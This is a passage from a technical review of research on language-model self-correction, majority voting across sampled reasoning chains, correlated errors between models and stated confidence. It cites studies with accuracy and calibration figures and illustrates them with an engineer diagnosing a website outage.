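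Constant rates are a strong assumption. Yang and colleagues found that their curves closely matched the measured accuracy of eight models over five rounds. But each round showed the model only its latest answer and asked the question again. Self-Refine puts the whole history in the prompt, so its rates may change between rounds. The fixing rate for the whole set of questions should also fall, because early rounds fix the easy mistakes and leave the harder ones.

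In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), Self-Refine fixed 17.3% of wrong answers and broke 4.5% of right ones across 680 model-problem pairs, which raised accuracy from 42.2% to 50.3%. If those rates held over repeated rounds, accuracy would approach 79%, which is hard to believe, since the models got most of these problems wrong at first. Samanta and colleagues found that models became worse at recognising right answers and leaving them alone as rounds went on, so the rate of breaking right answers can change too.

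### Early gains and where they came from

In early tests, Self-Refine raised the share of GPT-4's dialogue responses that judges preferred from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs GPT-4 sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%. But accuracy on mathematical problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this small gain to the feedback step. One wrong line in a calculation is harder to spot than a dull reply, and in 94% of the maths cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good.

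Shinn and colleagues also reported gains on reasoning. With Reflexion, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. But after each attempt, the software compared the answer with the correct one, and the model retried only the questions it had got wrong. The breaking rate was therefore zero, and accuracy could not fall.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares self-correction with and without access to the correct answers. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the correct answers determined when to stop revising. Part of that gain requires no reflection, because learning that a multiple-choice answer is wrong eliminates an option. When the model had to decide for itself when to stop, accuracy fell to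 38.1% after one round. GPT-4 declined less, from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K after two rounds. Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the critique prompt on two other models, and every one lowered accuracy.

They also found that some earlier gains came from a poor first prompt. One Self-Refine task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put more complete instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% in a single call, and revision lowered that to 75.1%. An engineer who wants explanations to account for the security warning should ask for that in the first prompt.

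### Reflection inside reasoning models

Those experiments used models from 2023. Current models learn during training to check themselves, so they might be better at it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematical problems. They used another model to mark every line where a chain reached a candidate answer. Human checkers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample of 100 chains. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

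More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

This method misses every correction that comes before the first candidate answer. If the model corrects an error in line 10 and reaches its first answer in line 40, the correction does not count as reflection. The finding is therefore only that these models gain little from rechecking a finished answer.

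Reflection could still be useful as training data. Kang and colleagues cut long chains after each of the first six candidate answers and trained two small models on each version, using the same number of tokens. Training on the longest version gave about 4 points higher accuracy than training on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. They suspect that longer chains help by showing several routes to the same solution.

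Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, came to a similar conclusion about two open reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 often double-checked its answer after giving it, but this corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ's double-checks corrected no wrong answers and made three right answers wrong.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each chain after that answer and prompted the model to find the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This fixed 43 of the 62, which shows that a better prompt can make the same model correct many more of its errors. But all 62 answers were wrong. An engineer who doesn't know which chains are wrong would have to give the prompt to the right ones too, and the experiment did not measure how many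 right answers it would turn wrong.

Prompting alone is often too weak to make a model correct its mistakes. In *ScRPO*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked two small reasoning models to check their own work, and average accuracy on five mathematical tests rose by 0.4 points for one and not at all for the other. They then trained the models on their own past errors, rewarding only the passage that analysed the mistake, and only when the new answer was right. This raised accuracy by 6.0 and 3.2 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the error analysis raised it by 3.7 and 1.8 points, so somewhat less than half of the gain came from the training in self-correction.

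### Where revision helps

Revision works well when answers are much easier to check than to find. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks where checking is easier to varying degrees. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. This is hard, but a proposed solution is easy to check line by line. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task from 75.6% to 93.6%. By their counts, it fixed about 74% of the wrong solutions and broke none of the correct ones.

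The same model's result on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, shows why net accuracy can mislead. Revision raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it overturned 77% of the right answers and fixed 12% of the wrong ones. A model that mostly guessed again would produce much the same pattern, because when nearly every answer is wrong, there are far more wrong answers to fix than right ones to lose.

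In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that the prompt needs adjusting. The engineer can monitor the rate by counting how many chains change their conclusion, which doesn't require knowing any right answers.

In the website question, a model can check whether an explanation accounts for the midnight failure and the security warning, since both are in the description. It can't check whether the certificate had expired, so its critique on that point adds no independent evidence.

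*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) is the widest comparison of models, covering 29 open-weight models and three tasks. One round of revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. In a separate test on the reading questions, all five critique prompts lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while prompts that pushed harder for a change turned more right answers wrong than they corrected.

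Some of Zhang's gains should be read with caution. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but such a low first score suggests that something in the set-up hurt the model's performance, much like the poor first prompt in the sentence-writing task. Despite the overall gain, revision also made 19.1% of the initially right answers wrong.

Revising only the answers that need it would be better. Zhang trained a small classifier to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective revision raised it to 86.0%. In other cases the classifier blocked useful revisions. Zhang calls these results exploratory. The classifier also needs training examples with known answers.

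In *Reflective Confidence*, Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025) intervene while the model is still writing. Their software tracks a running average based on the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. If the average falls below a threshold set from earlier chains, the software pauses the chain and prompts the model to review its reasoning so far. The model then continues from its own correction. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 83.3% with this method and a budget of 32 chains. A plain vote over 32 chains scored 70.0%, and the new method used 8% more tokens than the vote.

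Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the reflection itself mattered or just the second try. In a control version, the software went back one sentence and let the model continue without a critique. This rescued 35.4% of the interrupted chains, against 65.8% with reflection, and the overall score was 76.7%, against 83.3% with reflection. This is the right control, and many studies of self-correction lack one. However, the difference in overall score is only two problems, from one small model on one test.

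### Locating the first faulty step

A critique is more useful if it shows where the reasoning went wrong. If a chain has ten steps and each step has three possible continuations, there are 59,049 possible chains. Rejecting one finished chain rules out only that chain. Showing that its first step was wrong rules out all 19,683 chains that begin with that step. If the first error is in step five, the critique rules out the 243 chains that share those first five steps.

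Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, turn this idea into a theorem. They compare independent chains with attempts in sequence, where the prompt contains all the earlier failures and critiques. Suppose a solution needs 30 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8. An independent chain is then right about once in 800 attempts, and the number of attempts grows exponentially with the number of steps. With critiques that find the first faulty step, the number of attempts in sequence is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

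nWm + nW · ln(1/γ) / (rη) + ln(1/δ) / r²,

where n is the number of steps, W is the number of possible continuations at each step and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The other symbols come from the assumptions:

- At every point on a right path, the model gives a right next step a probability of at least γ.
- Once the same first mistake has occurred in m failed attempts, the critique identifies it with probability at least r.
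- Each time the critique flags a step, the odds of that step shrink by a factor of e^(−η) in later attempts, and the model leaves the scores of unflagged steps alone.
- The model never resumes from a point that lies beyond a flagged step.

The search also stops as soon as a correct chain appears, so someone or something must recognise it. Without such a check, the theorem implies only that a correct explanation will turn up among the attempts, and the engineer still has to identify it.

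The second assumption matters most. Wolf and colleagues prove that if the critique finds errors only in the second half of a chain, the chance of a correct first step doesn't improve until the model has made at least 2^(n/2) attempts. If the critique approves a wrong step and the model then favours that step, the chance of a correct solution falls.

Real models only partly meet these conditions. In a small test with planted errors, Qwen3-4B often identified the first wrong step but sometimes pointed to a later one. Wolf and colleagues found that reasoning models return to lines of reasoning they have already rejected. The researchers attribute many failed chains to these loops.

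Samanta and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale, with models of 3 to 120 billion parameters and six sets of questions. They had each model write one reasoning step at a time, then asked it to name the first faulty step in chains known to be wrong. The software cut the chain just before that step, and the model continued from there. The new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed when the steps that were kept were free of errors as when they still contained the first mistake. Models located errors better in separate steps than in running text, where they tended to pick a place after the first mistake. These comparisons are rough, because three stronger models judged which step was the first faulty one, and all three agreed in only 51% of cases.

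When the models also had to judge whether their answer was wrong, the method fixed 6.2% of wrong answers and broke 10.9% of right ones. Most of the damage happened when the model declared an answer wrong but couldn't find the error, or when it ran out of rounds. Samanta and colleagues changed the rule to keep the first answer in both cases, and revision then fixed more than it broke. An engineer can easily copy that rule.

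### Revising chains or drawing more

Revision should be compared with drawing more chains. In the procedure that Huang and colleagues tested, one round of critique takes three calls per chain: the first answer, the feedback and the new answer. Revising twenty chains about the website once therefore takes 60 calls, the same number as drawing 60 fresh chains, which would cut the standard error of the update's share from 0.11 to 0.06. Critique calls also have longer prompts, so counting calls tends to understate the compute that revision uses.

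Huang and colleagues ran such a comparison on GSM8K with a debate, in which three copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. With nine responses for each method, the debate scored 83.0% and a plain vote 88.2%. Zeng and colleagues' results favour critique, but they used it only where a chain faltered. On current evidence, asking for a revision of every chain is usually a poor use of calls, unless the critique has something definite to check. Sampling more chains can't help when the most common answer is wrong. In that case, a critique that identifies a specific unexplained fact, such as the security warning, might be a reason to override the majority vote.

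Revision also changes what the engineer's count estimates. With p(y | x) as before, write K(y′ | y) for the average probability that revision turns y into y′. The share of revised chains that end in y′ then estimates

q(y′ | x) = Σ p(y | x) · K(y′ | y), with the sum over all first answers y.

Suppose revision moves three of the twelve update chains to the certificate and changes nothing else. The counts go from 12, 5 and 3 to 9, 8 and 3, and the certificate's share rises from 25% to 40%. This is closer to the posterior of 71% worked out earlier, but a critique prompt that merely mentioned certificates could have had the same effect, whatever the evidence. After many rounds with the same K, the shares usually settle at values that depend only on K, not on the original sample. Markov chain sampling prevents this kind of drift with a rule for accepting or rejecting each change, but an ordinary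 critique has no such rule.

When a reasoning model revises its answer partway through a single chain, the revision is part of the original draw. The final answer is still a sample from p(y | x), and the engineer can count it as usual. Only a separate critique step produces the new distribution q.

The engineer should therefore store each chain's first answer beside the revised one and count the two sets separately. Running the same procedure on the hundred old incidents gives rough estimates of the fixing and breaking rates for this prompt and this kind of question. If 60 first answers were right and 40 wrong, a measured fixing rate of 15% would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, and a measured breaking rate of 5% would have a standard error of nearly 3 points. These estimates are precise enough to detect a harmful critique, but often too rough to confirm a small gain.

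## When agreement between chains is evidence of correctness

In the engineer's original sample, 60% of the chains named the faulty update as the cause. That agreement is evidence for the update only if wrong chains tend to reach different answers. When the model is uncertain, its guesses should be spread over several causes, but wrong chains that contain the same error agree as closely as correct ones.

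### How often wrong answers coincide

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and three of the chains are right. If the five wrong chains give five different answers, the right answer wins the vote by three to one. If all five give the same answer, the right answer loses by three to five. The chains are equally accurate in both cases, so accuracy alone does not determine whether the vote picks the right answer.

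Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures the difference with a collision index. It is the probability that two wrong chains, picked at random, give the same answer:

C = Σ n(a) · (n(a) − 1) / (n · (n − 1)), with the sum over all wrong answers a,

where n is the number of wrong chains and n(a) is the number that give the wrong answer a. With four wrong chains, three of them alike, C = 3 · 2 / (4 · 3) = 0.5. The engineer can compute the index for old incidents with a recorded cause. For the current failure, nobody yet knows which chains are wrong, so the engineer sees only the overall agreement.

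### Why a base model's agreement can be calibrated

Agreement between sampled answers is calibrated if the share giving the most common answer matches how often that answer is right. Although pretraining does not explicitly train models for this, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found it in nearly all the base models they tested, provided that the models answered directly and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning.

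Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from a model that is not calibrated. Suppose a base model gives its top answer to each of a set of questions a probability of 70%, but only 60% of those answers are right. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true text. Consider a rule that applies whenever the top answer has a probability of 70%. It multiplies the probability of every wording of that answer by e^τ, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With τ = −0.44, the top answer's probability drops to 60%, and the average penalty on these questions falls by about 0.02 nats. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule of this kind, with τ depending only on the top answer's probability, can lower its penalty.

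Training doesn't necessarily find every such improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that it finds the ones that are easy to learn, an assumption that theory only partly supports. Whether this rule is easy to learn depends on what the model can predict early on. To make "Paris" less likely in all its wordings, the model has to change the probabilities of the first token, which requires an internal estimate of how likely the text is to end in "Paris". The researchers prove that if the model has such estimates throughout the text, a small extra computation is enough to apply the rule. The condition for calibration is therefore that the model can predict the spread of its own answers from the question alone, whether or not it can identify the right one.

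The argument has two gaps that matter for current models. Reinforcement learning and preference training reward good responses instead of penalising improbable text, so they give no reason to expect calibration. A chain of thought can also violate the argument's condition, because the model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem until it has done the reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, using models from four families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, and sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1. Almost all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

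A comparison of three related Mistral models helps to show which stage of training harms calibration. The base model was fairly well calibrated, as was a version fine-tuned on example responses with the same kind of penalty as in pretraining. A version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was much less well calibrated.

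Base models that wrote a chain of thought before answering became underconfident on the mathematical problems. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but its lead over the other answers was modest. Post-trained models with chains were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder problem set. Because the direction of the error changes with the task, the engineer can't correct the agreement by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

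Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition directly. They added a small trainable component to Qwen base models of five sizes and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers on GSM8K. When the component learned this well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The test requires access to the model's weights but doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

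The engineer's model has probably been through preference training or reinforcement learning, and it reasons before naming a cause. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect agreement between its chains to be calibrated, though it doesn't rule calibration out.

### High agreement on hard questions

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course had sampled each question 50 times. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Spearman's rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 over twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. Agreement therefore carried some information about correctness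 in every combination, but never a great deal.

On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1's chains reached agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of entries, and the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini's chains agreed less on the same questions (0.82 on average, against 0.89), but the model was right slightly more often (52% against 48%). Treating the full model's agreement as a probability gives a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every question.

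The 48% is rough because the participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, nobody recorded the exact model versions or dates, and some GPQA questions may have a faulty answer key. Ding reran 48 of the questions with recorded versions and a single prompt. GPT-4.1's chains again agreed with each other more than the mini model's (0.89 against 0.82), but GPT-4.1 was again no more accurate, as each model answered 48% correctly. The sample was too small to confirm the differences in calibration and correlation.

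A test of three Claude models used ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions, and its correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74. Agreement can therefore still be useful on hard questions, depending on the model, but the test was small, so the margins of error are wide.

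For weaker models, agreement can be almost useless as evidence of correctness. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* drew 64 chains for each GPQA Diamond question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time when at least 75% of its chains agreed, but only 27.7% of the time when between 50% and 75% agreed, which is less than the 33.9% when even fewer agreed. Llama's most common answer was right 28.6% of the time at the highest agreement and 30.4% at the lowest, but Llama was barely better than chance on this test overall.

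Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most questions (56.6% of them for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama), but overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. This can happen because the gain on one question can be larger than the loss on another. If the right answer appears in 30% of chains and another answer is more common, voting can lower the chance of a right answer by at most 30 points. If the right answer appears in 40% of chains and is the most common, voting can raise that chance by up to 60 points.

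Stronger models make fewer errors, but most of their errors can still come with high agreement. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They compared the models' answers across altered versions of each question, such as rewordings, translations and shuffled options. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8.

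That figure is less bad than it sounds, because about 90% of all answers scored at least 0.8. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, about 6% of these high-consistency answers were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. Low consistency was therefore a good reason to recheck an answer, but checking only the inconsistent answers would have missed most of the errors.

### What reasoning does to the errors

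Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in training and size as well, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on agreement. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, which let users turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five tests eight times in each mode.

Switching reasoning on raised the collision index in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. On GPQA, where both modes chose from the same four options, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Reasoning also made the model more accurate, so its remaining errors were on harder problems, and that alone might have raised the index. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons on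 problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems.

If wrong answers coincide more often, voting should help less. But reasoning also leaves fewer questions where the outcome of the vote is in doubt. When at least half of eight chains are right, the right answer almost always wins, and the share of questions with fewer than half right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average with reasoning on.

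The two effects roughly cancel out. On MATH-500, Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones. Voting raised the reasoning models' accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and the others' by 3.5, but the reasoning models made far fewer errors to begin with, and error rates fell by about a quarter in both groups. On questions where some, but fewer than half, of the chains were right, voting selected the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This is consistent with concentrated errors hurting voting, but there were too few such questions to be sure.

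Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident chains, based on signals such as token probabilities, length and expressions of doubt, with eight models and five tests. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, so weighting had few chances to help. The study did not test methods that discard low-confidence chains.

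Agreement was still useful for ranking the answers. Outside MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.87 without reasoning and 0.81 with reasoning for the smaller Qwen model, and 0.89 and 0.83 for the larger one.

### When every chain makes the same error

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as that answer. In tests on trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

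Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and test. For self-consistent errors, the range was 0.36 to 0.54, which is around chance or worse. Other signals also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative because the definition of these errors almost guarantees that semantic entropy will fail. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether its own science answers were true, AUROC fell from 0.76 for inconsistent errors to 0.63 for self-consistent ones.

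More chains from the same model are unlikely to reveal such an error, so the engineer would need another reason to overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) examines this decision using 150 competition mathematics problems and three open reasoning models, starting from a vote over 16 chains. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 chains in only 43% of cases. Choosing perfectly among the existing answers would therefore have corrected fewer than half of the wrong votes.

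Ma and Zhang then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the winning answer if enough of them agreed on another. This almost never changed the result, and never did when the threshold was seven or eight responses.

Programs worked better. The model wrote code to solve the problem, the software ran it, and the outputs served as the new answers. Requiring five matching outputs corrected 2.81 wrong votes per 100 cases and made 0.67 right ones wrong. Requiring six corrected 2.59 and made no right votes wrong. The study doesn't show whether the improvement came from running the code or from writing the solution in a different form. For the website, the nearest equivalent is looking up the certificate's end date.

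Stricter thresholds mostly reduced the number of changes and did not reliably make each change safer. Requiring all eight programs to agree changed the voted answer on only eight distinct questions, too few to judge how reliable unanimity is.

Ma and Zhang also used a second model to overrule the first. A stronger second model improved the weakest model's results, but a plain vote among the second model's own eight responses beat the combination at every threshold. A weak model's vote isn't worth keeping as the default if a clearly stronger model is available.

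### Why other tests look better

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They sampled 40 answers per question from eleven models on nine sets of questions, including school arithmetic, multi-step factual questions and family relationships. For GPT-4, agreement had a Brier score of 0.119, against 0.154 for the better of two kinds of stated confidence. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it had a score of 0.154, against 0.252 for token probabilities. Three to five samples were enough for a notable improvement.

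They compared three ways of turning a set of answers into a confidence score: agreement, the most common answer's lead over the runner-up, and 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. For the engineer's sample of 12, 5 and 3, these give 0.60, 0.35 and 0.15, so at most one of them can be the probability that the update is the cause. Agreement worked best for most of the open models, while the other two were slightly better for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

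Much of the difference from Ding's results comes from the questions. Many of Lyu and colleagues' questions were easy for the stronger models, so confident answers were usually right. The wrong options in GPQA are meant to be plausible, which makes chains more likely to reach the same wrong answer. Models can also guess correctly by luck on multiple-choice questions, and no confidence score can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

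Althoubi calculates how much such guesses limit the score. Suppose a model's accuracy is a, the chance of a lucky guess is c, and the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. It then knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½ · (1 − K) · c/a.

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the GPQA questions correctly. Under these assumptions, with c = 0.25, 18% of its answers came from knowledge, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The limit is then 0.735, so its measured 0.605 is not as poor as it looks. Free-form explanations leave less room for lucky guesses, which is one reason not to apply GPQA figures directly to the website question.

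The studies also had different aims. Lyu and colleagues asked whether agreement beats other confidence scores, while Ding asked whether people can rely on it alone. Their direct comparisons are compatible. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the model's judgement of whether its answer was true, although the margins of error were wide. Even if agreement is the best available signal, it can still be a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct.

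Lyu and colleagues found that written reasoning improved the calibration of large models, while Nakkiran and colleagues found that it worsened the calibration of base models. Ding's data suggest a way to reconcile these findings, which seem to conflict. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned before answering GPQA questions, the accuracy of its most common answer rose from 52% to 58%, but its agreement stayed at about 0.8. This brought an overconfident model closer to calibration. In a base model that is already calibrated, raising accuracy without raising agreement equally produces underconfidence. Lyu and colleagues also used the Brier score, which tends to improve when accuracy does, so part of the improvement they measured may reflect better accuracy rather than better calibration.

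Lyu's and Nakkiran's groups both found that instruction-tuned models were harder to calibrate, though Nakkiran's Mistral comparison suggests that the tuning method matters.

### Errors shared between models

If a model repeats its own mistakes, asking a second model helps only to the extent that the second makes different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 exam questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

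The 33% baseline is too low because one wrong option often attracts more models than the others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by estimating each option's appeal from the remaining models. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the average was around 0.14, which is above chance but lower than Kim's figures might suggest.

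They also looked for pairs of models that fail more independently. Pairs whose free-text responses differed most in meaning shared about as many errors as the most similar pairs. A measure based on file compression predicted shared errors better. If a compression program finds little shared structure in two models' responses, beyond their mix of characters, the processes that produced them are probably different. By this measure, error overlap fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing a different kind of model helps, but even the most different pairs in this test shared errors more often than expected by chance.

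Shared errors can make a large panel surprisingly uninformative. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. Errors from different models had a correlation r of 0.591. The number of independent answers that N such answers are worth is

N / (1 + (N − 1) · r),

so 30 answers from 30 models are worth about 1.65. Repeated answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and the same formula makes 30 of them worth 1.1. The figures apply to small models and numerical estimates, but the formula shows why adding more voters soon stops helping.

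*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a vote among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the vote did not identify which one. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error in every sample on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with Kim's 60%, because Tan's percentage includes questions that the larger model answered correctly, while Kim counted only questions that both models got wrong.

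Tan and colleagues also detected errors without having a second model answer the questions. They fed it the first model's answers and trained a small classifier on its internal activations. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, combining this classifier with one trained on Qwen2.5-7B's own activations raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.879. The method needs labelled examples and access to the activations, which are rarely available for commercial models.

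### Working rules for agreement

Agreement is most useful for deciding where to put effort. Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed. The rule used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, and made no more errors. An engineer with fifty incidents could stop early on those where the chains agree and use the saved calls on the others. If a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences, someone should also check a random selection of the high-agreement cases, because that group can contain most of the errors.

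To treat agreement as a probability, the engineer has to check it against old incidents with known causes, and a precise estimate requires many of them. If 30 of 40 high-agreement diagnoses proved right, the 75% estimate would still have a standard error of 7 percentage points.

This estimate applies only to one model, one prompt and one kind of incident. Althoubi built a confidence score from six signals and applied it to a different model family from the one it was fitted on. The score still ranked answers fairly well in most cases, but its calibration was sometimes much worse. On Olmo models, the expected calibration error was 0.343 when the score was fitted on Gemma models, compared with 0.097 when it was fitted on Olmo models.

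Shuffling a list of possible causes also shows how much of the agreement depends on their order. Ding tested 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer was right on 50% of the questions in the original order and 29% after shuffling. For the full GPT-4.1, the figures were 46% and 39%. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the mini model's questions and 56% of the full model's. The drop in accuracy is uncertain with so few questions, but some of the agreement clearly came from the position of the options. If the update loses its lead when it moves down the list, its 60% was partly due to its position.

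An answer can pass this test and still be wrong. In the finance study, 77.7% of the high-consistency wrong answers were identical in every version of the question. Shuffling the list removes errors that depend on its order, but doesn't correct a mistaken belief about certificates.

A second model can help expose the first model's mistaken beliefs if it doesn't share them. Suppose two models each name the true cause in 70% of incidents. If they fail independently, both are wrong in 9% of incidents. If they name the same wrong cause in 60% of those cases, as in Kim and colleagues' data, a cause they agree on is right 90% of the time. But some incidents are hard for every model. If both are wrong in 20% of incidents, a cause they agree on is right only 83% of the time. The engineer can measure the overlap by running both models on the old incidents and counting how often they name the same wrong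 cause.

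## Asking the model how confident it is

Counting agreement between chains takes many calls and can't detect an error that every chain makes. Asking the model how likely its answer is to be right takes fewer calls. The reply, called its stated confidence, is generated text like the answer, and it changes with the wording and timing of the request and with the rest of the prompt.

### Five ways to ask

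In these sample prompts, a description of the website failure comes first.

| Method | Sample prompt | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Name the most likely cause, then give the probability from 0% to 100% that it is the true one." | One call |
| Several guesses | "List the four most likely causes, each with the probability that it is the true one." | One call |
| Phrase of certainty | "Name the cause, then pick one: almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely." | One call and a number for each phrase |
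| P(True) | "Proposed cause: an expired certificate. Is this the true cause? Reply only 'true' or 'false'." | A separate call and token probabilities, or many calls |
| Repetition | The percentage prompt, sent ten times | Ten calls and a rule for merging the replies |

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had base models with up to 52 billion parameters answer a question, then showed each model its answer with two options, true and false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to replying "true", so the model doesn't have to write a number. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved its calibration.

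The same researchers trained models to predict, before answering a question, the probability that they would get it right. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the predicted probability was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on Idaho's hall of fame. Training a model this way requires access to its weights and a set of questions with known answers.

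Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as a number or a word. They used about 10,000 arithmetic questions and labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. The labels were crude, since an easy multiplication got the same low figure as a hard one. They preferred stated confidence to token probabilities because token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording.

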